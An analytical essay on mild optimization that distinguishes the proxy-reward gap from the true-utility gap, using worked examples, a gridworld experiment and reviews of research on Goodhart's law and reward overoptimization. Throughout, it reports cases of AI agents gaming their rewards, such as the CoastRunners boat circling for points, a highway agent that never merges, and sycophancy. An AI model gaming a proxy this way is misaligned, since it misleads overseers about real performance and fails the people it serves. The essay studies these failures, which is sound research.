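# Measuring the cost of mild optimization: proxy-reward gaps and true-utility gaps

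## Mild optimization and the claim that it costs performance

Mild optimization is an approach in AI safety in which designers build a system to stop short of the highest score it could reach on its objective. They do this because the objective is nearly always a proxy. People can't write down everything they want from a machine, so they give it something measurable that roughly tracks what they want. A system that pushes hard enough on the measure tends to find ways to score well without doing what people want. This problem is generally called Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a short LessWrong wiki entry, plex and TurnTrout (2020) present mild optimization as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law by having the system pursue its goal less hard.

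The standard objection to mild optimization is that a system that holds back will perform worse than one that doesn't, and that nobody in a competitive market will buy the worse system. Evaluating this objection requires distinguishing two quantities. The *proxy reward*, written U, is the score that designers train or tell a system to optimize. *True utility*, written V, is how good the outcome is by the standard the designers had in mind when they chose the score. Unlike a *maximizer*, a mild design deliberately doesn't push U as high as it can.

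Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the same distinction between "proxy reward" and "true reward". Their proxies include both scores that engineers write in code and neural-network reward models trained on people's choices between outputs, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They say that most known cases of systems exploiting a proxy have been benign. But in their mathematical model, an agent capable enough to find the best policy for a fixed proxy over outcomes tends to produce catastrophe, while constraining its capabilities by the right amount produces outcomes that are valuable as well as safe.

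### The boat race

The best-known benign case is described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most humans take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that points would reflect racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to the moment they reappeared. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

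*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It traces the boat's circling to reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal. In this case, those rewards changed which policy was optimal. Anthropic lists both the boat and sycophancy in language models as instances of specification gaming.

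In the boat's case, U is points and V is something like finishing position. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, call these the observed and the true reward, and set the true reward in the lagoon at zero. They say that circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent that picked at random among high-scoring policies would likely have to give up only about 20% of its points to choose from a large range of winning ones.

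Two cautions about that number. Everitt and colleagues offer it as speculation, since they didn't run such an agent on CoastRunners. And OpenAI's 20 percent compares the agent with the average of human players, not with a winning run. OpenAI does add that circling beats any score possible by completing the course in the normal way, so the direction is safe, but the margin over a good winning run could well be smaller than 20%. (Even taking 20% at face value, a drop from 120 points to 100 is a loss of one sixth.)

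Ranked by points, the boat that won the race would come out as the worse racer. OpenAI had planned to rank by points, having put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for comparing learning algorithms on racing games. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is fine when the aim is to measure how well an algorithm optimizes whatever objective it is given, since an agent that finds a loophole has done that well. It becomes a problem when someone wants the agent to win the race.

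### Designs that stop short

Most mild designs start from a *reference policy*, a trusted way of behaving that the design stays close to. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, takes the reference policy from human demonstrations. For a language model, the reference policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

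A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's actions by U and picks at random from the top fraction q of them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer built on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes. Its safety guarantee comes from the fact that it makes any single action at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does.

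Other designs limit the average shift instead, and for that one needs a measure of distance. The *KL divergence* of a policy π from the reference policy π₀ is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on actions that π₀ rarely takes. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If π always gives an answer that π₀ gives one time in fifty, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

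The *KL-regularized policy* is the one that maximizes average U minus β times this divergence. It has a closed form, the reference probability times an exponential in the proxy reward, divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

This follows from rewriting the objective in terms of π\* as β ln Z − β D(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π\*. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it approach the maximizer. The penalty applies to the average log-ratio and puts no fixed cap on any particular action, so an action that is rare under the reference can still receive most of the probability if its U is high enough.

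*Best-of-n* limits the amount of search by drawing n outputs from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest U. No output can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because it has only n chances to be drawn.

*Early stopping* means halting training before U peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to halt, meant to keep the agent out of *overoptimization*, the range in which V falls as U rises. Early stopping gives up proxy reward more or less by definition, because it limits the total pressure on the proxy and U rises with that pressure.

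A *satisficer* accepts any option whose U clears a good-enough threshold. This limits how high a score the system needs, but not how it reaches that score. A satisficer might therefore build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this problem if handing decisions to a maximizer would be bizarre under its reference policy.

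It helps to run these designs on the same problem, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains one small enough to work by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature on which C gets full marks, giving proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy is informative on the answers the reference policy normally gives, since it correctly ranks A above B. But the maximizer always outputs C, the worst of the three, because C has the highest proxy score.

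The paper's example ends there, but the definitions above are enough to calculate the results for the mild designs. The table also has a column for a variant in which C is a rare, excellent answer rather than a hack, with true acceptability 1.0 and a spurious score of 0.1. Its proxy reward is still 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, so none of the proxy numbers change.

| Policy | How often it gives C | Average U | Average V if C is a hack | Average V if C is excellent |
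|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.755 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.889 |
| Best-of-10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 | 0.918 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 | 0.920 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

(Early stopping is missing because its result depends on the path of training. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.6 would accept A or C, so in the original problem its true utility could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.)

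The quantilizer scores 0.016, or 2.5%, lower than the maximizer on U. On V, it scores twice as high as the maximizer if C is a hack, and 8% lower if C is excellent. The proxy scores don't show which case applies, so the 2.5% gap can't be used to measure the loss in true utility. Nor does the boat story show that mild optimization never reduces performance, since every mild design in the table scores lower on V than the maximizer when C is excellent. Copying the reference policy outright, the most cautious option, does worse than the other mild designs in both cases.

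### The performance tax and the argument from competition

People who worry that safety makes AI systems less competitive often speak of an "alignment tax". Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divides this tax into types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, and the *performance tax* is the one relevant to mild optimization. If the unaligned model has performance Z on some capability X, and the more aligned model has performance Z′ < Z, then there is a performance tax on X. Developers have usually estimated it from the drop in benchmark scores after alignment training. Sometimes the scores rose instead, which Leike counts as a negative tax.

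His reason for caring is competition. Suppose several companies have roughly equally capable pretrained models, and one of them makes its model more aligned at some cost in capability X. Customers who care about X then have an incentive to move to a competitor that hasn't paid this cost. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market. He is writing about alignment work in general, but the reasoning carries over to mild optimization easily enough:

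1. Mild designs score lower than maximizers.
2. Systems that score lower lose customers to systems that score higher.
3. So competition removes mild designs.

This argument is valid if "score" means the same thing throughout, but the claim that mild designs score lower leaves "score" undefined.

If "performance" means proxy reward, it is unsurprising that mild designs score lower, because the maximizer is by definition the system that gets the most proxy reward. (A badly trained maximizer might score below a mild design, but then it has failed at maximizing.) The argument then depends on customers choosing between systems by proxy reward. Some might, if their only information is a leaderboard based on something like the proxy. But a customer who wanted a system that wins boat races, and who could watch the races, would not choose by proxy reward.

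If "performance" means true utility, it's much more believable that customers will leave a system that performs worse, at least where they can tell. But the claim that mild designs have lower true utility is then a factual one about particular tasks and proxies, and comparing proxy rewards won't establish it. In the three-answer problem, every mild design has lower true utility when C is excellent, but none does when C is a hack.

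It is easy to show that mild designs get less U, but this doesn't show that they get less V, so conclusions about customers that assume a shortfall in V don't follow. "Score" could also mean a third thing, the evidence customers actually use to choose (the *buyers' score*), which may follow U, V, or neither.

Leike's definition also leaves this open, since it refers to performance on capability X without fixing how to measure it. If X is collecting points in CoastRunners, a boat that finishes the race has a performance tax of about a sixth on the figures from Everitt and colleagues, but if X is racing, the same boat has a large negative tax. A customer who "cares about capability X" presumably cares about the capability itself, so Leike's definition is most naturally about V. The problem arises when someone uses a proxy reward for Z.

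The claim that mild optimization lowers performance conflates two quantities. The proxy-reward gap is how much more proxy reward the maximizer gets than the mild optimizer. The true-utility gap is how much more true utility it produces, and is negative when the mild design is better. Whether the argument from competition succeeds depends on which gap an experiment has measured and which gap customers respond to.

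## The proxy-reward gap, the true-utility gap and how they are related

Let $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$ stand for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]$ for its average true utility. The proxy-reward gap and the true-utility gap are then

$$G_U=\mathbb{E}_{\max}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{mild}}[U],\qquad G_V=\mathbb{E}_{\max}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{mild}}[V]$$

The gaps differ because a policy's score can overstate how well it does. Its *inflation* is the size of the overstatement:

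$$I(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]$$

Every policy's true utility is therefore its proxy reward minus its inflation. Subtracting the mild design's true utility from the maximizer's gives

$$G_V=G_U-\bigl(I(\max)-I(\text{mild})\bigr)$$

So the true-utility gap is the proxy-reward gap minus whatever extra inflation there is in the maximizer's score.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any two policies as long as U and V share a scale. Subtracting minutes of commuting from a score out of ten, for example, requires first deciding how to convert them. If a proxy overrates everything by the same amount, that constant appears in both inflations and cancels, so the two gaps are equal. The proxy-reward gap is misleading only when inflation differs between the two policies.

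The optimizer's curse is a general reason to expect the proxy to overrate the maximizer more than the quantilizer. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, the estimate for that option is on average too high, even if all the estimates were unbiased beforehand. This is only a tendency, and the opposite can happen. In the three-answer problem, when the rare answer C is excellent, the proxy underrates the maximizer by 0.36 and the quantilizer by only 0.296, so the true-utility gap (0.08) is five times as large as the proxy-reward gap (0.016).

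The proxy-reward gap can't be negative if the maximizer is exact and both designs choose from the same options. A mild design's average U is a weighted average of the scores of individual actions, so it can't exceed the highest score. The gap is zero only if the mild design also picks a top-scoring action every time. A positive gap is therefore not evidence that the mild design loses true utility. The size of the gap can be informative, but only when combined with some assumption about how the proxy differs from true utility.

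The literature uses similar terms for different quantities. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward of a single output, which is inflation with the sign flipped. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "proxy-gold gap" for the amount by which the reward the proxy predicts for a policy exceeds the reward from a larger "gold" model that stands in for true utility. This is also inflation. Neither term compares two designs, so a large gap in either sense shows that a policy's score is misleading but doesn't show what a mild design would give up.

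### One exploit among a hundred actions

Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions and its reference policy takes each equally often. For 99 of the actions, U and V are equal, with values of 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 1.00. The remaining action is an exploit with a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true utility of 0.

The maximizer always takes the exploit, so it gets U = 1.5 and V = 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten actions with the highest U, which are the exploit and nine honest actions whose values range from 0.92 to 1.00 and add up to 8.64. Its average U is (1.5 + 8.64)/10 = 1.014, and its average V is 8.64/10 = 0.864. Subtracting the quantilizer's averages from the maximizer's values gives a proxy-reward gap of +0.486 and a true-utility gap of −0.864. The true-utility gap is 1.35 lower because inflation (U − V) is 1.5 for the maximizer but averages 0.15 for the quantilizer,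 which takes the exploit one time in ten.

If the exploit is replaced with an action that scores 0.01 and is worth 0.01, the maximizer gets 1.00 on both measures and the quantilizer gets 0.955 on both. No action's proxy reward overstates its true utility, so both gaps are 0.045, and the quantilizer does lose that much true utility. In a third version, the odd action scores 1.5 and is worth 1.5.

| The odd action | Maximizer's U and V | Quantilizer's U and V | Proxy-reward gap | True-utility gap |
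|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit (U = 1.5, V = 0) | 1.5 and 0 | 1.014 and 0.864 | +0.486 | −0.864 |
| Honest and poor (U = V = 0.01) | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.955 and 0.955 | +0.045 | +0.045 |
| Honest and outstanding (U = V = 1.5) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.014 and 1.014 | +0.486 | +0.486 |

As with answer C in the three-answer problem, the proxy scores are the same for the exploit and the outstanding action, but with the outstanding action the quantilizer gives up a third of the available value. Mild optimization is a large benefit when the exploit is present, but someone who measured its cost by the proxy-reward gap would think that cost about eleven times as high as with the poor action in the exploit's place.

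The quantilizer's average V also depends on q. With the exploit present and q = 0.02, the quantilizer chooses between the exploit and the best honest action with equal probability. Its average V is 0.5, slightly less than the 0.505 that the reference policy gets with no optimization. The best setting is q = 0.14, which gives 0.873, and by q = 0.5 the average has dropped to 0.745. An engineer who finds the exploit, deletes it and maximizes over what's left does better than all of these, with a V of 1.00.

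### Errors that behave like noise

Most proxies err a little on every action, where the proxy above was exactly right on 99 of them. The simplest model of this is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and both have normal distributions. Gao and colleagues derive what this implies for an action whose score is u:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\mathbb{E}[V]+\lambda\,\bigl(u-\mathbb{E}[U]\bigr),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

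An action scores above average partly because it is good and partly because error raised its score, and λ is the share of the excess that reflects quality. Best-of-n, quantilizers and KL-regularized policies all choose among the reference policy's outputs using U alone, so the same linear relationship between proxy reward and true utility holds for their averages. The true-utility gap between any two of them is therefore λ times the proxy-reward gap.

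If V and X each have a variance of 1, λ is one half. Best-of-1000 stands in for the maximizer here, because a normal distribution has no highest value and so no exact maximizer exists. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, and the largest of ten averages 1.54. Since U has a standard deviation of √2, best-of-1000 averages 4.584 on the proxy and best-of-10 averages 2.176, a gap of about 2.41. On true utility they average 2.292 and 1.088, a gap of about 1.20.

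In this case, only half of the proxy-reward gap is a real loss of true utility. That loss is still large, since ten draws bring less than half the true improvement over the reference policy that 1,000 draws bring. The model is a counterexample to the claim that mild optimization must sacrifice no true utility because proxies are flawed. In this model, λ stays above zero however noisy the proxy is, so optimizing harder always adds some true utility. If the error has nine times the variance of V, the true-utility gap is a tenth of the proxy-reward gap, which might be small enough to ignore but still favours the maximizer.

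Gao and colleagues point out that under this model the gold reward has to rise whenever the proxy reward does, but in their experiments it rose and then fell. So real reward models must make errors of some other kind. One candidate they discuss is that a reward model learns a rule from ordinary answers and then applies it where it no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

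### Heavy-tailed errors

The Gaussian result can fail even when the error X is independent of V, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider selecting only actions whose U exceeds a threshold when X has a much heavier tail than V. As the threshold rises, the average V of the selected actions returns to the average over all actions. A very high U requires either a very high V or a very large error, and very large errors are so much more common that a very high U gives almost no information about V.

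A quantilizer selects in this way, because taking the top fraction q means keeping everything above some threshold. As q shrinks, its proxy reward grows without limit, while its true utility rises at first and then falls back to the reference policy's level. The proxy-reward gap between an extreme quantilizer and a moderate one can therefore be arbitrarily large, even though the moderate one has more true utility. When the error is independent of V, selecting on U can't push average V below the reference policy's, because a higher V always makes it easier to clear the threshold.

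A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. These policies move a very small amount of probability onto very extreme scores. Suppose the reference policy's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 one percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average U by about 15 with a KL divergence of roughly 0.15 nats. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by the same 15 with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If V is light-tailed, a divergence this small can barely change average V.

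These policies are one of many families of high-scoring policies, and Kwa and colleagues say that the training dynamics determine which one a developer gets. Still, a low KL divergence alone doesn't rule out an inflated score. A developer could report a small shift from the reference policy and call the new policy mild, even though nearly all of its gain in proxy reward came from errors.

Evidence from 2024 on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors was mostly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model gave ambiguous results on random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A chat model that output the best of these strings one percent of the time would move 13.35 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03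 in average reward, far less than ordinary selection would gain by moving as far. They didn't search all possible strings, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. But heavy tails are probably not the main reason that optimizing against such models eventually makes results worse.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the main reason is dependence between the error and V. Their example has V following a standard normal distribution, with an error of variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. But very high scores now come almost entirely from middling actions with lucky errors, so V stays bounded however high U climbs. (The paper puts the limit of V at 0. It looks as though it should be 1, because among the middling actions those with V near 1 need the least luck, but this doesn't affect the point.)

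Heavy tails can also increase the true utility lost through mild optimization. If V is heavy-tailed and the error is light-tailed, a very high score almost always reflects very high true utility, so a design that avoids extreme scores gives up most of the possible gain. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are likely to be heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward to a fixed range would rule out heavy-tailed errors, but would also remove its incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

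### Proxies that correlate well with the goal

The proxy-reward gap may be a poor estimate of the true-utility gap even when the proxy correlates well with true utility. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether such correlation is enough, using nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents got less true reward.

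They then measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, once for a version from the first one percent of training and once for the version with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the later version but generally still high, and agents exploited the proxy anyway. The correlation was negative in only one of the four environments they tested, a highway-merging task in which the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Larger agents learned to keep their car from merging so that the more numerous cars on the main road didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the car that never merged, and its passengers, stationary.

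Correlation is still informative. Pan and colleagues saw no exploitation where the correlation was very high, and the most where it was negative. For four of the nine proxies, the true reward didn't drop. In Riverraid, for example, they rewarded agents for surviving without shooting and counted the game score as the true reward. Larger agents did better on both, because surviving longer took them past more checkpoints.

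The hope is weak because a correlation describes how U and V vary together under one policy, whereas a gap compares two policies. In the hundred-action example, U and V have a correlation of about 0.87 under the reference policy because they agree on 99 of the 100 actions, but the maximizer never takes any of those 99.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the situations and actions a base policy produces. It counts an optimized policy as reward hacking if that policy earns less true reward than the base policy. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), an objective that penalizes distance from the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and it keeps the optimized policy closer to the base policy when the correlation is weaker.

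A bound of this kind takes only a few lines. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy π₀. Then U equals r times V plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and doesn't correlate with V under π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy π can raise the average of this remainder by more than √χ², where χ² = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1 is another measure of distance from the reference policy. Writing ΔU and ΔV for π's average gains over the reference policy, it follows that

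$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In the hundred-action example with the exploit, χ² is 9 for the quantilizer and 99 for the maximizer. The bound guarantees the quantilizer a true utility of at least 0.56, which is above the reference policy's 0.505. It guarantees the maximizer only at least −0.03, which is uninformative because every action in the example has a true utility of 0 or more. The actual values are 0.864 for the quantilizer and 0 for the maximizer. The same correlation therefore supports the quantilizer's score fairly well but barely supports the maximizer's, and estimating the true-utility gap requires both.

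*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower expected true reward. The paper shows that when an agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically. For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. So a proxy may rank a few existing systems correctly and still misrank the next system trained against it.

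### When maximizing has to end badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) looks for conditions under which maximizing a proxy is guaranteed to lower true utility. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and true utility increases with each of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

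Their illustration is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. V is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy, U, counts only revenue and engagement quality because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being. Then U is 2 and V is 16. Shifting resources evenly towards the proxy attributes brings all four to 5, where U is 10 and V reaches its maximum of 20. The maximizer continues until U and V are both about 14.1, which leaves V lower than it was at the start. Relative to a design that stops where V peaks, the maximizer has a proxy-reward gap of +4.1 and a true-utility gap of −5.9. A design that stops earlier, at U = 6, has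 a V of 18.8, and optimizing further would improve V until U reached 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimization settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could take a little more from it and spend that on something the proxy counts. They acknowledge that this need not be bad. For true utility to fall below any level you care to name, they require two further things:

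1. For every level of utility, the set of affordable states that reach it is *compact*. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or undesirable.
2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

Compactness follows if, among other technical assumptions, every attribute has diminishing returns relative to the resources it requires. The paper also proves that if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the margin, and the agent doesn't waste resources, then every gain in proxy reward close enough to the starting point is also a gain in true utility. Mild designs that stop inside this region therefore give up true utility they could have gained.

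*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) argues that compactness is the wrong condition. One reason is that it is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee a loss of true utility unless the lowest possible values are low enough. In Neth's example, true utility is V = x + y, where x and y are two goods that can't fall below zero and must satisfy the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone, and maximizing it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Compactness holds whatever the starting point, but true utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when starting from x = y = 3 and rises from 4 to 4.25 when starting from x = y = 2.

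The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility function with a lower bound. If V is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states, the proxy maximizer still ends up in the same state, which ranks just as low, but compactness no longer holds. This objection seems right, since there could easily be a limit to how bad things can get, and a condition for proxy failure shouldn't require that there is no such limit.

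Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best feasible state keeps at least one attribute outside the proxy above its minimum. It implies that maximizing the proxy doesn't reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds when some attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum now, and every feasible state that minimizes it is worse than the present one. It implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If its papers currently have some significance, and no quantity of insignificant papers could make up for losing it, the policy will eventually make things worse than they are now.

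The conclusion follows quickly from Actual Balance because that assumption contains most of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result is already that the neglected attributes end at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that such a world is worse than today's. The assumption is still useful because it replaces a question about the shape of a utility function with one that people can actually argue about, which is whether there is anything outside the proxy whose loss no gain inside it could make up for. There probably is for a boat race or a department's research, but there may well not be for a narrow task with a thorough test suite.

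Neth also defines *ideal proxy loss*, the best achievable V minus the V that the proxy maximizer reaches, and *actual proxy loss*, the current V minus the maximizer's V. Starting from x = y = 3, these are about 2.4 and 1.75. Both help to bracket the true-utility gap, which differs from them because it involves a mild design. The ideal loss is the most by which any mild design could beat the maximizer, and the actual loss is the amount by which a design that changed nothing would beat it.

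In the model of Marklund and colleagues, changing nothing yields much higher true utility than maximizing the proxy. True utility lies between −1 and 1, so Neth's complaint about unlimited utility doesn't apply. They compare the maximizer with policies that carry no information about the environment or the goal, such as an untrained neural network. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, with a proxy based on outages and periodic simulation tests. If the agent does nothing, the grid keeps the value it had. Even random actions are unlikely to cause much harm, because people only accept competent pull requests. A highly capable maximizer of the same proxy can do far worse. This result depends on two substantive assumptions: that a capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would leave the world much worse than an incompetent one would, and that designers can't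 supply the prohibitively large amount of information that a safe proxy would need.

Neth states explicitly that the results on neglected attributes concern the long run, not how quickly a maximizer gets there. The results also don't show where true utility peaks along the way. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means pushing the proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether V is rising or falling, not V itself, but Neth concedes that even this is hard to know when the harm arrives late or has other causes.

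## Small environments that score the same agents on both measures

To measure both gaps, an experimenter has to know true utility, which is rare outside a simulation. In a small simulated world, the experimenter can define both U and V, let agents learn from U alone, and score every agent on both. Two experiments from 2017 and 2019 did this for quantilizers. Both are old for machine learning research and used weak agents, but the first is simple enough for a reader to check most of its results by hand.

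### A gridworld with a corrupt tile

Everitt and colleagues used a gridworld of 25 tiles, where an agent can move one tile or stay put at each step. An ordinary tile gives a reward of 0.1 per step and a goal tile gives 0.9. One corrupt tile gives an observed reward (U) of 1 but a true reward (V) of 0. The researchers tried boards with one, two and four goal tiles, and ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

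*Q-learning* is a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much observed reward each action will bring in the long run and picks the action with the highest estimate. Here it also took a random action 10% of the time in order to explore. *Softmax* Q-learning gives every action some probability of being picked, with higher probabilities for higher estimates. The quantilizer wanders until it has visited every tile, then picks at random from the tiles whose observed reward is at least some threshold, goes there and stays. (In effect, its reference policy picks any tile with equal probability. If five of the 25 tiles clear the threshold, q is 0.2.)

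The table takes Q-learning as the maximizer and calculates both gaps from the average rewards.

| Goal tiles | Agent | U | V | Proxy-reward gap | True-utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | – | – |
| 1 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.035 | +0.252 | −0.026 |
| 1 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | +0.085 | −0.369 |
| 1 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | −0.020 | −0.124 |
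| 1 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | −0.056 | −0.040 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | – | – |
| 4 | Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 | +0.267 | −0.102 |
| 4 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | +0.006 | −0.729 |
| 4 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 | −0.002 | −0.657 |
| 4 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | +0.009 | −0.756 |

With four goal tiles, the quantilizers and Q-learning earn almost the same proxy reward, but the quantilizers earn at least 70 times as much true reward. Someone who saw only the proxy rewards (the U column) would conclude that softmax was the only bad agent and that the others were interchangeable.

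Softmax loses far more proxy reward than any quantilizer and gains little true reward in return. The two rewards differ only on the corrupt tile, by exactly 1, so an agent's inflation equals the share of time it spends there. With one goal tile, that share is 91% for Q-learning and 64% for softmax. In the other 36% of its time, softmax earned about 0.1 per step, the reward of an ordinary tile. Softmax randomizes over single steps, whereas the quantilizer randomizes over destinations. Most of softmax's steps still lead back to the corrupt tile because they depend on its estimates, so the randomness mainly adds time on tiles with little reward on either measure. Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which one action leads to an honest state and a great many lead to a corrupt one. Softmax then spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state however much it randomizes, while a quantilizer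 picks each state half the time.

Some quantilizers beat Q-learning even on observed reward, because Q-learning keeps exploring and stepping off the highest-reward tile, whereas a quantilizer stays put once it has settled. The proxy-reward gap can't be negative when measured against an exact maximizer, which would stay on the corrupt tile and get U = 1 and V = 0. Compared with that agent, the quantilizer with threshold 0.2 and one goal tile has a proxy-reward gap of 0.162 and a true-utility gap of −0.378. For threshold 0.8 and four goal tiles, the gaps are 0.085 and −0.765.

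The quantilizers' true rewards vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.35 in several rows. A quantilizer settles permanently on one tile, so each run earns a true reward of about 0.9 or about 0. If 85 runs in 100 settle on a goal tile and 15 on the corrupt one, the average is 0.765 and the standard deviation is 0.32, which are the figures Everitt and colleagues report for threshold 0.8. A user who runs such an agent once has roughly a one in seven chance of getting almost no true reward.

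This also means that the averages are less precise than they look. The difference between 0.765 and 0.738 amounts to three runs in a hundred. All three thresholds should give the same agent, because no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. The definition of the quantilizer implies that its V should average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles roughly match these values, but the one-goal results don't, since 0.133 and 0.049 are much too far below 0.45 to be due to chance over 100 runs. The paper gives no explanation, so the four-goal results probably deserve more weight.

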